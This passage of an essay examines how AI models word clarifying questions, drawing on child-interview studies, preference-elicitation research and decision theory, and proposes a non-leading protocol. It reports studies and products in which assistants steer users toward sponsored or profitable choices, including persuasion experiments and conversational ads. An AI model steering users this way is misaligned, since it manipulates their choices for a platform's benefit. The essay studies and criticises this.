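| Llama 2, adapted instructions | 18.0% | 4.9% |

Comparing GPT-4 Turbo's 67.8% with the psychologists' 5.4% is unfair. The model reached that figure only after the researchers had rewritten the instructions to suit it, with less explanation and more examples of good and bad questions. The psychologists used the original instructions, had no special training in investigative interviewing, and could not look at the guidance again once they had started. With the original instructions, the model reached 10.2%.

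The test also provides little evidence about leading questions. Another version of GPT-4 sorted the questions into types, but the researchers left out the suggestive type because identifying a suggestive question often requires more context than the question itself. "Tell me about the band" would therefore count as an invitation even if nobody had mentioned a band.

### Why performance fell in live interviews

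In the second test, GPT-4 Turbo conducted 16 interviews in Japanese with simulated children. Each simulated child had nine correct details to disclose, and a program chose the child's replies based on research into how real children respond to different types of question. The researchers compared the model with people who had interviewed the same kind of simulated child in earlier studies.

| | Recommended questions | Non-recommended questions | Correct details, out of nine |
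|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.69 | 17.69 | 1.56 |
| Students, no feedback | 8.13 | 8.75 | 2.38 |
| Professionals, no feedback | 12.25 | 14.50 | 3.06 |
| Professionals, after feedback | 18.75 | 6.81 | 5.38 |

The professionals were clinical psychologists and police officers. The model did far worse than those who had received feedback on earlier practice interviews, but it did not differ significantly from those who had received none. The gap between 18.75 and 8.69 recommended questions is therefore due partly to the feedback and partly to the model's weakness.

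The simulated children were reluctant to talk about abuse. They often said "I don't know" or changed the subject, and the model went along with them. When it asked one child how she had almost collapsed while playing, she said she loved anime. The model asked what she had been watching, and they ended up discussing the penguins in *Madagascar*. A trained interviewer would have let her finish and then returned to what she had said about playing. In the written test, a human interviewer had already kept the child on the subject.

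Järvilehto and colleagues suggest that models do worse in live dialogue because developers train them to be helpful by following the user's lead, which gives them little practice at pursuing a subject the other person avoids. This is plausible, but the two tests also differed in language, instructions and scoring, so the change to live dialogue may not explain the whole drop.

For an assistant, following the other person's lead is often right. If the son is discussing venues and then says that his mother hates parties, the assistant should stop discussing venues. The closed questions are more worrying, although the scoring may overstate their number. "Could you tell me what happened?" counted as closed because a child may answer only "yes", whereas most adults would understand it as a request to explain. The researchers could not eliminate this polite phrasing by changing the instructions.

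The scoring also differed, because human operators had classified the people's questions and a program classified the model's. When human coders checked a fifth of the program's decisions, they agreed with 76.5% of them. That gave a kappa of 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about 57% of the time, so the program's coding was only moderately reliable.

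But coding errors probably don't explain the gap with the best professionals. The program classed 33% of the model's questions as recommended. Even if every disagreement in the sample had been a good question that the program marked as bad, the true share would be about 56%, well short of the 71% that professionals achieved after feedback.

### Short prompts, examples and fixed scripts

Before these interviews, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo long instructions containing guidelines and interview protocols, and it asked long, complicated questions with several parts. A shorter prompt, with a brief description of the task and four rules, led to simpler questions about one thing at a time. The researchers judged this from trial interviews and did not report a measured comparison. The short prompt also included instructions to ask open-ended questions and never leading ones, yet two-thirds of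 the model's questions in the live interviews were of the wrong type. One of the four rules was to check the child's answers for accuracy and consistency, which may have made this worse because checking is easiest with closed questions.

Shorter prompts do not always work better. *LLMREI* (2025) tested a chatbot that interviews clients about what they need from new software, a task closer to an assistant's job. With a short prompt, the chatbot more often introduced its own ideas, for instance by asking whether the client would like appointment reminders or a loyalty programme. With a long prompt, it was better at summing up at the end. If the chatbot suggests appointment reminders before the client has described his business, nobody will know whether he would have asked for them, though he may be glad to hear about them. In the written test with excerpts, examples of good and bad questions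 seem to have helped more than explanations did, whatever the prompt's length.

A model may also do better at some stages of an interview than at others. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) reports two experiments with children who had witnessed a staged event. In the first, either a model or a person wrote the questions for a friendly opening conversation, and all the children then answered the same questions about the event. Children who got the model's opening questions talked more and remembered the event more accurately. In the second, all the children had the same opening conversation, and the model and trained interviewers wrote their own questions about the event. The model asked fewer questions than the trained interviewers and used fewer open prompts. It drew more correct details per question, but the children also made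 more errors about central parts of the event.

These three studies are not independent, because Julia Korkman worked on all of them. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026) lists her among the researchers on the latest one.

One way to prevent a model from asking bad questions is to give it a fixed list. ChatCharlie, the chatbot that Dando and Adam found to improve witnesses' recall a week later, used such a list. In their first accounts, witnesses gave it about as many correct details as they gave a human interviewer (37.0 against 39.5, not a significant difference). With a fixed list, a chatbot cannot drift off the subject or flatter anyone, but it also cannot follow up an unexpected detail with a cued invitation.

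### What newer models do

A newer model is not automatically a better interviewer. *AI Conversational Interviewing* describes instructions written for GPT-4o to interview Germans about migration without steering them. When the researchers tried the same instructions on the newly released GPT-5, it lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they went back to GPT-4o. Different instructions might well have suited GPT-5, but a result for one model, good or bad, may not hold for the next.

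Not every study finds that models ask too few questions. *Can AI interview?* (Rogers and Carlsen, 2026), an experiment with 41 university students, found that a small model running on a local computer asked more than twice as many questions as human interviewers did. The students wrote about 65% more in reply to the model, so they probably wrote less per question.

There is some evidence that language models can avoid leading questions. In *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026), two AI systems interviewed 70 professionals about how they use AI at work, and both asked very few leading or suggestive questions. One of the systems, also called SparkMe, simulates how the conversation might continue before choosing a direction. It favours questions that cover the planned topics or turn up new themes, and avoids prolonging the interview unnecessarily.

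This score does not penalise leading questions, and an example from the tests shows why that could matter. SparkMe was interviewing a language model that played a legal professional. SparkMe suggested thinking of AI as "a kind of 'stress test' for your own reasoning", and asked how the interviewee deliberately arranged his work to get the most from this. He replied that he treated AI as a deliberate stress test. The question begins with "how" and allows a long answer, so it would be classed as good in a simple count. But it included both the comparison and the assumption that he did this on purpose, and he accepted both, where a real lawyer might have objected.

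Outside research interviews, most of the evidence is about whether assistants ask questions at all. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions. On asking clarifying questions, the assistants averaged 24.2%. Four of the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%, while 12 older ones scored under 10%. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 of 100 sessions of simulated office work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23.

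The examples in that study suggest that the models differ in style. GPT-5.2 asked an option-posing question, whether to use the first quarter of the financial year or of the calendar year, which is reasonable if the file contains both. Claude asked an open question about what format the user would like the output in. But these are single examples, and nobody appears to have published a count of how often current assistants ask open questions in ordinary use.

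A count of how often language models ask open questions would depend heavily on the definition of "open". *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) uses an automatic test that accepts a question as open-ended if its list of choices includes something like "other". "Rooftop, garden party, restaurant or other?" would pass, although a police interviewer would call it option-posing.

Assistants can also ask many questions without learning much about what the user wants. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) examined the questions three recent open-weight models asked when a robot's plan did not match a person's goals. Most of the questions were about how the plan fitted the goals rather than about the goals. Fewer than a fifth of the questions from one model, Qwen3.5, were purely about the goals. This resembles the interviewer bias that Ceci and Bruck described.

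### Does training on approval favour lists?

If people would rather pick from a list than explain what they want, training models on their approval could teach assistants to offer lists. No study seems to have tested this directly, but there are hints that this may happen.

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, people rated the AI interview at least as highly as an ordinary survey on most points, and a large majority said it captured their views much better. Yet many said they would prefer the survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Typed answers also became shorter after about the tenth exchange. Open questions are tiring to answer in writing, so users may rate them lower even when they are more helpful.

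Preference models, which predict what people will approve of and are used in their place during training, may add a bias of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that, for a question about research, preference models picked a vague answer listing broad points over a specific one, while most people preferred the specific one. The test compared answers, not clarifying questions, so it shows only that training can introduce a bias toward lists that users don't share.

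### What developers' written rules say

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, tell models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking. The model should usually make an attempt and mention what else it would help to know, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. The document also forbids steering users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or selectively emphasising points.

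Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, advises it to look for ways to ask questions without stopping work on long tasks, or to make its choices clear and reversible. The constitution rules out influencing people in ways that bypass their rational judgement. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

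These rules would prohibit an assistant from hiding the six flights of stairs to get the son to choose the rooftop. They are less suited to carelessly worded questions. An assistant that labels the rooftop "(Recommended)" may have no agenda, and the label discloses its influence, so the question could comply with both documents and still lead the son to choose the rooftop.

A company's general aims also don't guarantee how its models behave. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Anthropic's models supported users' control over their decisions better overall than any other developer's, but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1% against an average of 42.1%. Those models predate the 2026 constitution, and the score doesn't measure how they word clarifying questions.

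## When should an assistant ask, and when should it offer options?

OpenAI's advice to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking is an informal version of a calculation from decision theory, called the value of information:

value of asking = expected payoff after the answer − expected payoff without it − cost of asking

An answer improves the result only if it can change what the assistant does. If the assistant would book the same restaurant for 12 guests as for 20, asking the son how many are coming wastes his time.

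Suppose half of all users who mention a parent's birthday want a party. The right kind of plan is worth 10 points to the user, the wrong kind is worth nothing, and answering a question subtracts 1 point. An assistant that guesses is right half the time, so it earns 5 points on average. It could instead ask a balanced question, "Would she like a party or something else?", which 90% of users answer correctly. Or it could ask, "A party, right?" In this invented example, 98% of users who want a party say yes, but so do 40% of those who don't want one.

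| Out of 100 users | "A party or something else?" | "A party, right?" |
|---|---|---|
| Want a party and say so | 45 | 49 |
| Don't want one but say they do | 5 | 20 |
| Chance that an answer in favour of a party is true | 90% | 71% |
| Chance that an answer against a party is true | 90% | 97% |
| Get the right kind of plan | 90 | 79 |
| Value of asking | 9.0 − 5 − 1 = 3.0 | 7.9 − 5 − 1 = 1.9 |

The leading question is still better than guessing, because someone who says "no" despite such an obvious hint almost certainly means it. But 69 of the 100 users say "yes", and a "yes" is much weaker evidence of what they want than it seems.

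An assistant that took every answer as true would miss the difference, because it would expect to earn 10 points after either question and would value both at 4.0. If users found it quicker to say "yes" than to think about alternatives, the assistant would even rate the leading question slightly higher.

The formula also implicitly assumes that the question leaves the user's preference unchanged. It subtracts the payoff for a user who hasn't heard the question from the payoff for one who has, which makes sense only if both would judge the plans in the same way. In the example, 20 users agree to a party they don't want. If the question leads 12 of them to want one, 91 users end up with the plan they now prefer, one more than after the balanced question. An assistant scored on how users feel afterwards would then have an incentive to lead them, as Carroll and colleagues described, and the formula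 would assign the higher value to "A party, right?"

Developers can't easily correct for this, because they don't know the 98% and the 40%. Their records would show only that 69 users in 100 said yes. If they compared this with the 50 in 100 who choose a party after the balanced question, they would learn that the wording matters, but not which users it misled.

### How many questions are worth asking?

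The value of a question also depends on how well the assistant can guess the answer. If 90% of users wanted a party, the assistant would earn 9 points by assuming one. Even the balanced question would then add nothing, because an answer against a party would be as likely to be wrong as right. The assistant would do best never to ask, even though one user in ten would get a party they didn't want.

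Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse this problem with a simple model. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. On each feature of the result, a user departs from the group's taste with a fixed probability. The user starts with one point for each feature and loses one for each question the assistant asks and each wrong guess it makes.

Suppose there are ten features and two groups of equal size, and users have a 10% chance of departing from their group on each feature. Without asking, the assistant gets five features right on average. After one answer, it can infer the user's probable group and guess the other nine features with 82% accuracy. Subtracting one point for the question and an average of 1.62 for wrong guesses gives a score of 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38. If users depart from their group 40% of the time, the answer is much less useful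 for predicting the other features. The average score then falls to 4.68, below the 5 it gets by guessing, so the assistant should not ask.

Now suppose one group contains 90% of users, again with a 10% chance of leaving. An assistant that asks nothing and caters to the majority scores 8.2 on average, and asking one question would lower this to 7.38. But with no questions, users in the majority get 9 points and those in the minority get 1. Park and colleagues therefore also consider a developer who cares about how unequal the scores are. They tested this on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and subtracting 0.3 points for each question. Four questions gave the best average result. As they put more weight on the worst-served people, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

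Greater concern about inequality doesn't always justify asking more questions. In the simple model, when questions are more burdensome, the best number to ask first rises and then falls as this concern grows, because the questions themselves leave everyone worse off.

It is a good argument for asking people with unusual wishes, who gain most from a question. A mother who hates parties is probably one of them. But the model assumes that every answer is correct and that preferences are fixed, so it treats balanced and leading questions alike. Park and colleagues give the example of a traveller who doesn't know the city and so doesn't know what kind of visitor she is. In their model, she can still say accurately which of two places she prefers.

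### Choosing the next question

A common way to choose a question is to estimate which one would most reduce the assistant's uncertainty. *DeepProbe* (2017) describes a shopping chatbot that worked this way. When someone asked how to connect a tablet to a television, it fetched matching advertisements. If the customer didn't click on one and the chatbot was still unsure, it asked about the product attribute, such as connector size, that would best narrow the options. Its designers limited its questions to attributes because other questions might confuse customers and were hard to evaluate mathematically.

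Language models removed that limit because they can write a question about almost anything. In 2023, Belinda Li and colleagues proposed generative active task elicitation, in which a model interviews the user by writing its own questions or inventing borderline cases for the user to judge. Users reported that this raised considerations they had not thought of. That may be a benefit, but it also means the questions did more than reveal existing preferences.

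Developers have since trained models to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with written profiles of people's taste in films. A large model ordered the facts in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question to match each one. The researchers then deleted the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. They trained a smaller model to reverse this process by taking a partial profile and producing the question that would recover the next missing fact.

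The trained model recovered more of the profiles than before, and it learned to move gradually from general to specific questions. Police interviewers use a similar order, but a general question isn't always open. One of the researchers' examples, "Do you like action movies?", is general but still option-posing.

The training questions carry a further risk, because the large model that wrote them already knew the answers. One viewer's profile recorded a limited interest in animated musical dramas, and the model wrote a question asking whether the viewer had any interest in them. The question would come at the end of the conversation, but someone who hadn't seen the profile would be unlikely to think of it even then. A model trained on such questions could learn to guess what people like and ask them to confirm it.

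The test wouldn't penalise this. Another language model simulated the user, looking up each answer in the profile and returning "I don't know" if it wasn't there. Real people without an opinion often give one anyway. Like the shoppers in CoShop, these simulated users could not form a preference that their profile didn't contain.

*AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses no training. It has a language model write many questions about a vague search, filters out the weaker ones and has a model simulating the user answer the rest. For the search "teddy bear", the questions might be about colour or size. The best questions led to better search results than questions written by people. But the simulated user was told to be cooperative and knew exactly what it was looking for, so a question that suggested an answer could do little harm.

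*NBQ* (2026) describes a system that treats answers more realistically, allowing for people who reply only in part or somewhat at random. This helps with careless replies, but leading questions produce errors that mostly go in one direction. In the party example, the balanced question produces five mistakes in each direction, while the leading question produces 20 mistaken answers in favour of a party and one against. A method that treats both kinds of error as random noise would still trust a "yes" to the leading question too much.

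### Attributes first, then examples

People also seem to like different questions at different points in a conversation. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, gave 328 people eight scenarios in which the user's wishes ranged from vague to clear, and asked them to choose the assistant's next reply. When wishes were vague, most people chose a question about an attribute, such as the genre of a film. As wishes became clearer, more people chose questions about particular items, which eventually became the most common choice.

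This is plausible, since it is easier to choose between two comedies once you know you want a comedy. For the birthday, that would mean asking how lively the day should be before comparing two restaurants. But the survey shows which questions people liked, not which ones drew truer answers. Xia and colleagues then trained a system on people's judgements about which questions suited a set of film conversations, so the system learned which questions people approve of.

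In one of those conversations, a user wants something light-hearted and mentions *What We Do in the Shadows*. The assistant asks whether he would prefer that or *Jojo Rabbit*. He turns out to like quirky fantasy and the director Taika Waititi, so the assistant recommends *Hunt for the Wilderpeople*. Waititi directed or co-directed all three films. The question may have helped the user notice what he liked, but it gave him no chance to prefer a comedy by another director.

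### What options add and what they leave out

Options save the user effort and can show him possibilities he didn't know about. They also let him correct a misunderstanding quickly, because rejecting "dinner for 30" is easier than foreseeing that the assistant might assume it.

Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, found evidence both for and against showing people something concrete. They showed ten people screens that Claude had generated for tasks such as planning an event on a budget, and asked what they would change. The participants suggested 332 changes, many of which they might never have mentioned without the prompt. Yet some found it hard to think of alternatives to a screen that looked finished. One said his thinking had "converged on it", and another said plain boxes would have made him feel free to ask for changes.

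Kim and colleagues suggest offering several alternatives, or a rough sketch, to help people recognise what they want. This should work for many of the 332 changes, such as replacing a timeline with a calendar. But 34 of them were about whether part of the screen should exist at all. When the screen showed the budget as a pie chart, one person wanted a more detailed chart, while another didn't care about the proportions and rejected the chart altogether. A choice of three pie charts would have suited the first person but wouldn't have addressed the second person's objection.

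In the survey experiments on job preferences, people who wanted something that wasn't on the list usually chose from the list anyway. An assistant can include this risk in the calculation. Suppose its list covers what 80% of users want, and the rest pick a wrong option without complaint. The assistant subtracts 0.5 points for the effort of choosing from the list and 1.5 points for the effort of answering an open prompt in writing. The open prompt leads to the right plan 90% of the time.

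| Value of the right plan | List of options | Open prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 0.9 × 5 − 1.5 = 3.0 |
| 10 points | 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 7.5 | 0.9 × 10 − 1.5 = 7.5 |
| 50 points | 0.8 × 50 − 0.5 = 39.5 | 0.9 × 50 − 1.5 = 43.5 |

The numbers are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. A wrong plan does more harm when the choice is important, while typing an answer takes the same effort, so open prompts make more sense for important choices and lists for trivial ones. A list also works better when it covers every possibility. "Lunch or dinner?" covers most of what a restaurant booking allows, but three venues cover very little of what a son could do for his mother. If open answers were so vague that the assistant misread a third of them, the list would be the better choice in all three rows.

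Order is the least serious of the usual complaints about lists, since users are only slightly more likely to choose an option because it comes first. A recommendation can influence the choice more, and whether that helps or harms the user depends on what the assistant knows.

An assistant can also answer and ask at the same time. *Towards Better Health Conversations*, a 2025 paper on assistants for medical questions, describes several designs. One early version suggested possible causes of a symptom straight away and then asked questions, while another asked questions for at least four turns before suggesting anything. The last version the researchers tested put clarifying questions in one column and kept the current answer visible in another. A user can see how his replies change the answer, and he can ignore the questions if the answer is already good enough. But an early answer can influence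 what he says next. Someone who has just read that he may have migraine could start describing his headache as one, and a son who sees a finished party plan may not say he had lunch in mind.

In a second study, with 12 people, Kim and colleagues found that reactions to being asked depended more on the person than on the task. An assistant might therefore learn whether someone prefers lists or open questions, but it should do so carefully. People who like lists may like them partly because lists spare them the thinking, and people check a plan less carefully after answering questions about it.

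### Would a random order help?

The economist Martino Banchio considers an assistant that also has aims of its own, beyond helping the user. In an article for Bocconi University, he writes that an assistant's power lies in which questions it asks and in what order. He argues that varying the order is essential because the assistant doesn't know the user's preferences.

The argument comes from a mathematical model in *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026). The platform that runs the assistant gets a different payoff from each item, and the user doesn't know the items in advance. Each question divides the remaining items into groups, and the user picks the group that is best for him on average, until only one item is left. Banchio and colleagues prove that no other way of asking gives the platform a higher payoff than offering one item at a time, as in "Do you want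 this, or something else?"

Suppose the platform earns 10 points for booking a rooftop or a garden but only 1 for a restaurant. To one son, the rooftop is worth 4 points, the garden 0 and the restaurant 6. The assistant asks, "The rooftop, or something else?" The other two venues are worth 3 points to him on average, so he takes the rooftop and never gets to the restaurant, which he would have liked better. The assistant hasn't lied or hidden anything. It could not have steered him to the garden, though, because in this model a user never ends up with an item worth less to him than the average of all the items.

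A fixed order sometimes works against the platform. A second son values the rooftop at 0, the garden at 4 and the restaurant at 6. When the assistant offers the rooftop first, he turns it down and then picks the restaurant over the garden. If the assistant had started with the garden, he would have taken it, since the other two are worth 3 to him on average. The platform can protect itself by starting with the rooftop half the time and the garden the other half.

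| Average points | Rooftop always first | Rooftop or garden first, at random |
|---|---|---|
| First son | 4 | 5 |
| Second son | 6 | 5 |
| Platform, from the first son | 10 | 5.5 |
| Platform, from the second son | 1 | 5.5 |

Randomising guarantees the platform an average of 5.5 points from either son, while a fixed order can leave it with 1. Randomising leaves the sons no better off in total, and the second is worse off. Starting with the restaurant would have given both sons their favourite, but the platform's best strategy never does that because the platform earns least from the restaurant. Banchio and colleagues show that with *n* items, randomising guarantees the platform at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what it could earn if it knew the user's tastes, whereas a fixed order may guarantee almost nothing.

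So this is a good argument for platforms to randomise, but it doesn't show that randomising protects users. A reader of only the Bocconi article could easily miss this. An assistant with no aims of its own might still shuffle its options for a separate, modest reason, which is to keep the same option from always benefiting from coming first.

In the model, being able to leave protects users. If a user may have a good alternative elsewhere and the platform doesn't know how good it is, the platform does best to show longer lists some of the time and give every item a chance of appearing. If he has nowhere else to go and doesn't know what the platform is hiding, it does best to show him only its most profitable item. Someone who asks one assistant to plan a whole birthday may be closer to the second case than he realises.

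### Questions chosen to sell

The value-of-information formula works for any payoff, including a company's revenue. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) describes a system that talks to customers about saving for retirement. It chooses moves, such as asking a question, showing a calculation or offering a call with an adviser, to lower a customer's "resistance" and bring about a sale or a similar commitment. In the paper's examples, resistance ended at about 0.08 when the system matched its moves to the type of customer, and above 0.6 when it chose at random.

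One of its questions was whether the customer was looking for types of account, investment strategies or planning calculators. This is a reasonable question, and nobody could tell from its wording that the system had chosen it to overcome resistance. Checking each question for leading language would therefore not be enough to detect steering.

Even the answer to an honest clarifying question can be worth money to an advertiser. When someone booking a hotel tells the assistant his budget, dates and preferred area, he also reveals which advertisements he might click on. *Ads in Conversations* (2024) analyses a platform that gathers information about the user as he talks and picks the most profitable moment to hold an ad auction. The company running such a platform may have a reason to make the assistant ask another question even when it already has enough information to help.

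In the ChatGPT conversations analysed in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), users went against the assistant's attempts to steer the conversation more often than they followed them (24.6% of turns versus 18.3%). The remaining turns contained no such attempt. But most of these attempts were presumably harmless suggestions about what to discuss next. Conversations in which steering succeeded also tended to go deeper, which might give companies that profit from long conversations a reason to encourage steering.

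An AI assistant that tries to sell can influence people's choices much more than a search engine does. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose a book to receive, using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine, close to the 20% expected if they had ignored sponsorship, and 61.2% of the time when an assistant tried to persuade them. The vast majority didn't notice any steering. The experiments tested persuasion in general, so they can't show how much of this effect a well-chosen question would have had alone.

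Amazon's shopping assistant suggests questions for shoppers to click on, and advertisers now pay for some of them. Intentwise, a company that helps businesses advertise on Amazon, gives the example of someone looking at televisions. An ordinary suggestion might be "Which TV features are essential for gaming?", and a sponsored one "Which Samsung TVs are good for gaming?", with a small grey "sponsored" label. According to Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026), the sponsored prompts began as a test in November 2025 and became generally available in the United States on 25 March 2026. Amazon enrols existing campaigns automatically and charges advertisers when shoppers click.

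The shopper puts these questions to the assistant, so they are not clarifying questions, and in one way that makes them more suggestive. A shopper who clicks on the question about Samsung appears in the record to have asked about Samsung himself, although he may only have wanted a good television for games. Unlike the ordinary question, the sponsored one doesn't help him work out what he needs before it narrows the choice to one brand. He may still learn something useful from the answer, and he can at least see from the label that somebody paid for the question.

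Perplexity, a search assistant, had tried a similar idea from late 2024, placing sponsored questions among its suggested follow-ups. Amazon has gone further. In August 2025 it brought sponsored products into conversations with its Alexa+ assistant (Amazon Ads, *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI*, 2025), and in June 2026 MediaPost's *Amazon Drives Conversations Through AI Ads Across Open Web* reported that Amazon's prompts would also appear in display advertisements on other websites. ChatGPT carries advertisements too, and *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT* (Adams, 2026) describes a trial that lets companies buy them through Amazon. These advertisements appear beside the conversation, not as paid questions within it, and there is no public evidence that advertisers influence the clarifying questions ChatGPT asks.

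The commercial effect of Amazon's prompts seems real but moderate. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who use a prompt keep talking about that brand, and that adding prompts to one type of advertisement raises conversions by 6%. Amazon published these figures to attract advertisers, and they don't show whether the extra buyers found a television that suited them or would have been happier with another brand.

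## What would a non-leading protocol for assistants look like, and how could it be tested?

Wording rules can keep an honest assistant from accidentally suggesting an answer, but they can't stop a company from steering users deliberately, because it can do so with neutrally worded questions. The nine steps below are a proposal that combines police interviewing methods with the research on preferences. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

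| Step | Where it comes from | Support when the subject is a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Say why you are asking | The "engage and explain" stage of PEACE | Analogy |
| Invite a free account | PEACE and the NICHD Protocol, and surveys in which a list displaced people's own answers | Evidence |
| Follow the user's own words | The cued invitations of the NICHD Protocol | Analogy |
| Ask for what is missing | Interviewers' repeated requests for recall, and experiments in which people listed their aims | Evidence |
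| Explain unfamiliar features before asking about them | The sweater study by Saracay and colleagues | Evidence from one small study |
| Offer options late and balanced, with "none of these" and "no preference" | Survey experiments with lists and "no opinion" answers | Evidence, though "none of these" may help only a little |
| Return to an open prompt | What NICHD interviewers do after a closed question | Analogy |
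| Read back the goal, marking who said what | The closure stage of PEACE, and experiments on remembering whose idea something was | Some evidence |
| Let the user revise it | The closure stage of PEACE | Analogy |

### How far the evidence supports each step

*Gaining best quality evidence from witnesses*, a set of British training slides, suggests that officers tell a witness "I wasn't there and I don't know what you saw". An assistant can truthfully say much the same about the user's mother. Nobody seems to have tested whether saying so changes the preferences people state.

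A single free account of someone's preferences would miss a lot. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students what mattered in choosing an MBA programme, a decision they had all made recently. The 62 students who completed the task properly wrote down an average of 7.4 aims. They then ticked the aims that mattered to them on a list of 28, and marked which of these matched something they had written. On average, they had thought of 6.0 of the ticked aims themselves and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw them. Some of these ticks may be mere agreement, since ticking takes little effort. But the students also ranked the aims, and 71% had left at least one of their top five off their written list.

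An assistant that asks once and then starts work will therefore often miss something important. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010), the same researchers looked for ways to help people list more aims. Naming categories worked, and so did warning people that important aims were missing and then challenging them to do better. Showing sample aims helped less. This suits a non-leading protocol, because a category such as "cost" suggests much less than an example does. Interviewers also ask more than once. The Post Office's *A guide to interviewing* lists a second and a third free recall before any probing, and the College of Policing's *Witnesses' own words and open questioning* suggests prompts such as "Is there more you can tell me?"

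Other evidence supports offering choices sooner. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI more accurately by making choices than by writing a prompt, and the AI could predict as well from two choices as from a prompt. People were also poor judges of which method worked better for them. Some preferences, such as how much risk to accept, are probably easier to show than to describe, so an assistant should offer examples sooner when asking about these. But choices among given options can't reveal a wish for something else, and a written prompt gives the AI no chance to ask a follow-up question.

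Returning to an open prompt after a closed question lets the user say why he chose an option, or that he didn't much care.

Reading the goal back is the riskiest step, because a summary can attribute things to the user that they never said. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* compares 15 statements that officers wrote for witnesses with what the witnesses had actually said. All 15 contained errors, and 13 included details that the witness had never mentioned. An assistant can avoid many such errors by quoting the user.

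People may also accept a false summary. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and had them mark how far they agreed with statements about it. They secretly altered three of each person's answers, then discussed the answers with them. People accepted 39% of the alterations. When they answered questions about the film again soon afterwards, 68% of the altered answers they had accepted had shifted towards the false version, while only 19% of their unaltered answers had changed at all. When people did correct an alteration, 64% of the corrections were nearer the false answer than their original mark was.

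*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found something similar when 50 people compared pairs of AI responses. When the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice, they reported only 9% of the swaps, though some may have noticed and said nothing. An assistant will sometimes misread a user's answers, so when it checks its understanding, it is probably better to ask "What have I got wrong?" than "Is that right?", which invites a "yes", though this too is untested.

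The case for marking who said what is stronger. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, people were much worse at remembering whose idea it was if the chatbot had been involved. When the idea came from the chatbot and the person had written the sentence, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than for unaided work. If people were right nine times in ten about their unaided work, they would be right only about three times in ten here. A user who accepts an assistant's suggestion of a rooftop and plans the rest himself is in much the same position, so he can't be relied on to remember later where the rooftop idea came from.

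### The birthday conversation again

The son asks for help with his mother's 70th birthday. This time the assistant replies, "You know your mother and I don't, so before I look anything up, tell me what you have in mind. It's fine if you haven't got very far." The assistant doesn't mention a party, guests or a venue.

He writes that it will probably be lunch at home, because she hates fuss and tires easily, but that a 70th ought to be more special than last year. The assistant repeats his words and asks for more, "You said it ought to be more special than last year. Tell me more about that." He says that last year she cooked for everyone and spent the afternoon washing up. This time he wants her to do nothing, and to see some people she misses. The assistant says, "Tell me about the people she misses," and he describes three old colleagues from the school where she taught.

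The assistant then asks whether he has left anything out, naming categories but no examples. "People often forget something important at this stage. Is there anything else about the people, the place, the food or the cost?" He remembers that her brother, who lives with her, can't leave the house, and says he can spend about £400. Her brother couldn't attend at any venue on the original list of rooftop, garden party and restaurant, unless the garden was her own.

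Two details are still missing, so the assistant asks, "What date do you have in mind?" and "How many people would that be?" He says the Saturday after her birthday, and eight people including the colleagues.

Next, the assistant tells him about an option he may not know about: "Some caterers will cook, serve and wash up in a private home, even for a group this small. It would take up most of your £400, and she might not like having strangers in her kitchen."

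The assistant offers options only at this point, in random order. "A caterer could make lunch for all eight of you. She'd have no work to do, but it could tire her. Or you could cook for the family and invite her colleagues to tea another day, which would be calmer, but you'd be hosting twice. Or everyone could bring a dish, which would cost least, but she might end up organising it. You can also choose none of these, say you have no preference, or take time to think about it."

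He chooses a plan with two separate days and a caterer for the family lunch, a combination that was not on the list. The assistant says, "Tell me how you came to that." He explains that he has just learned caterers take such small jobs, and that he already knew a crowd would wear her out. Neither reason is that the assistant seemed to prefer the plan.

The assistant reads the goal back. "You told me that she hates 'fuss', tires easily and misses three colleagues. You also said that she shouldn't have to cook or wash up, that her brother can't leave the house, and that you have about £400. I suggested the caterer and the separate tea, and you combined them. I've also assumed you want a quiet lunch without music, which you haven't said. What have I got wrong or left out?" He replies that she loves music but can't stand speeches.

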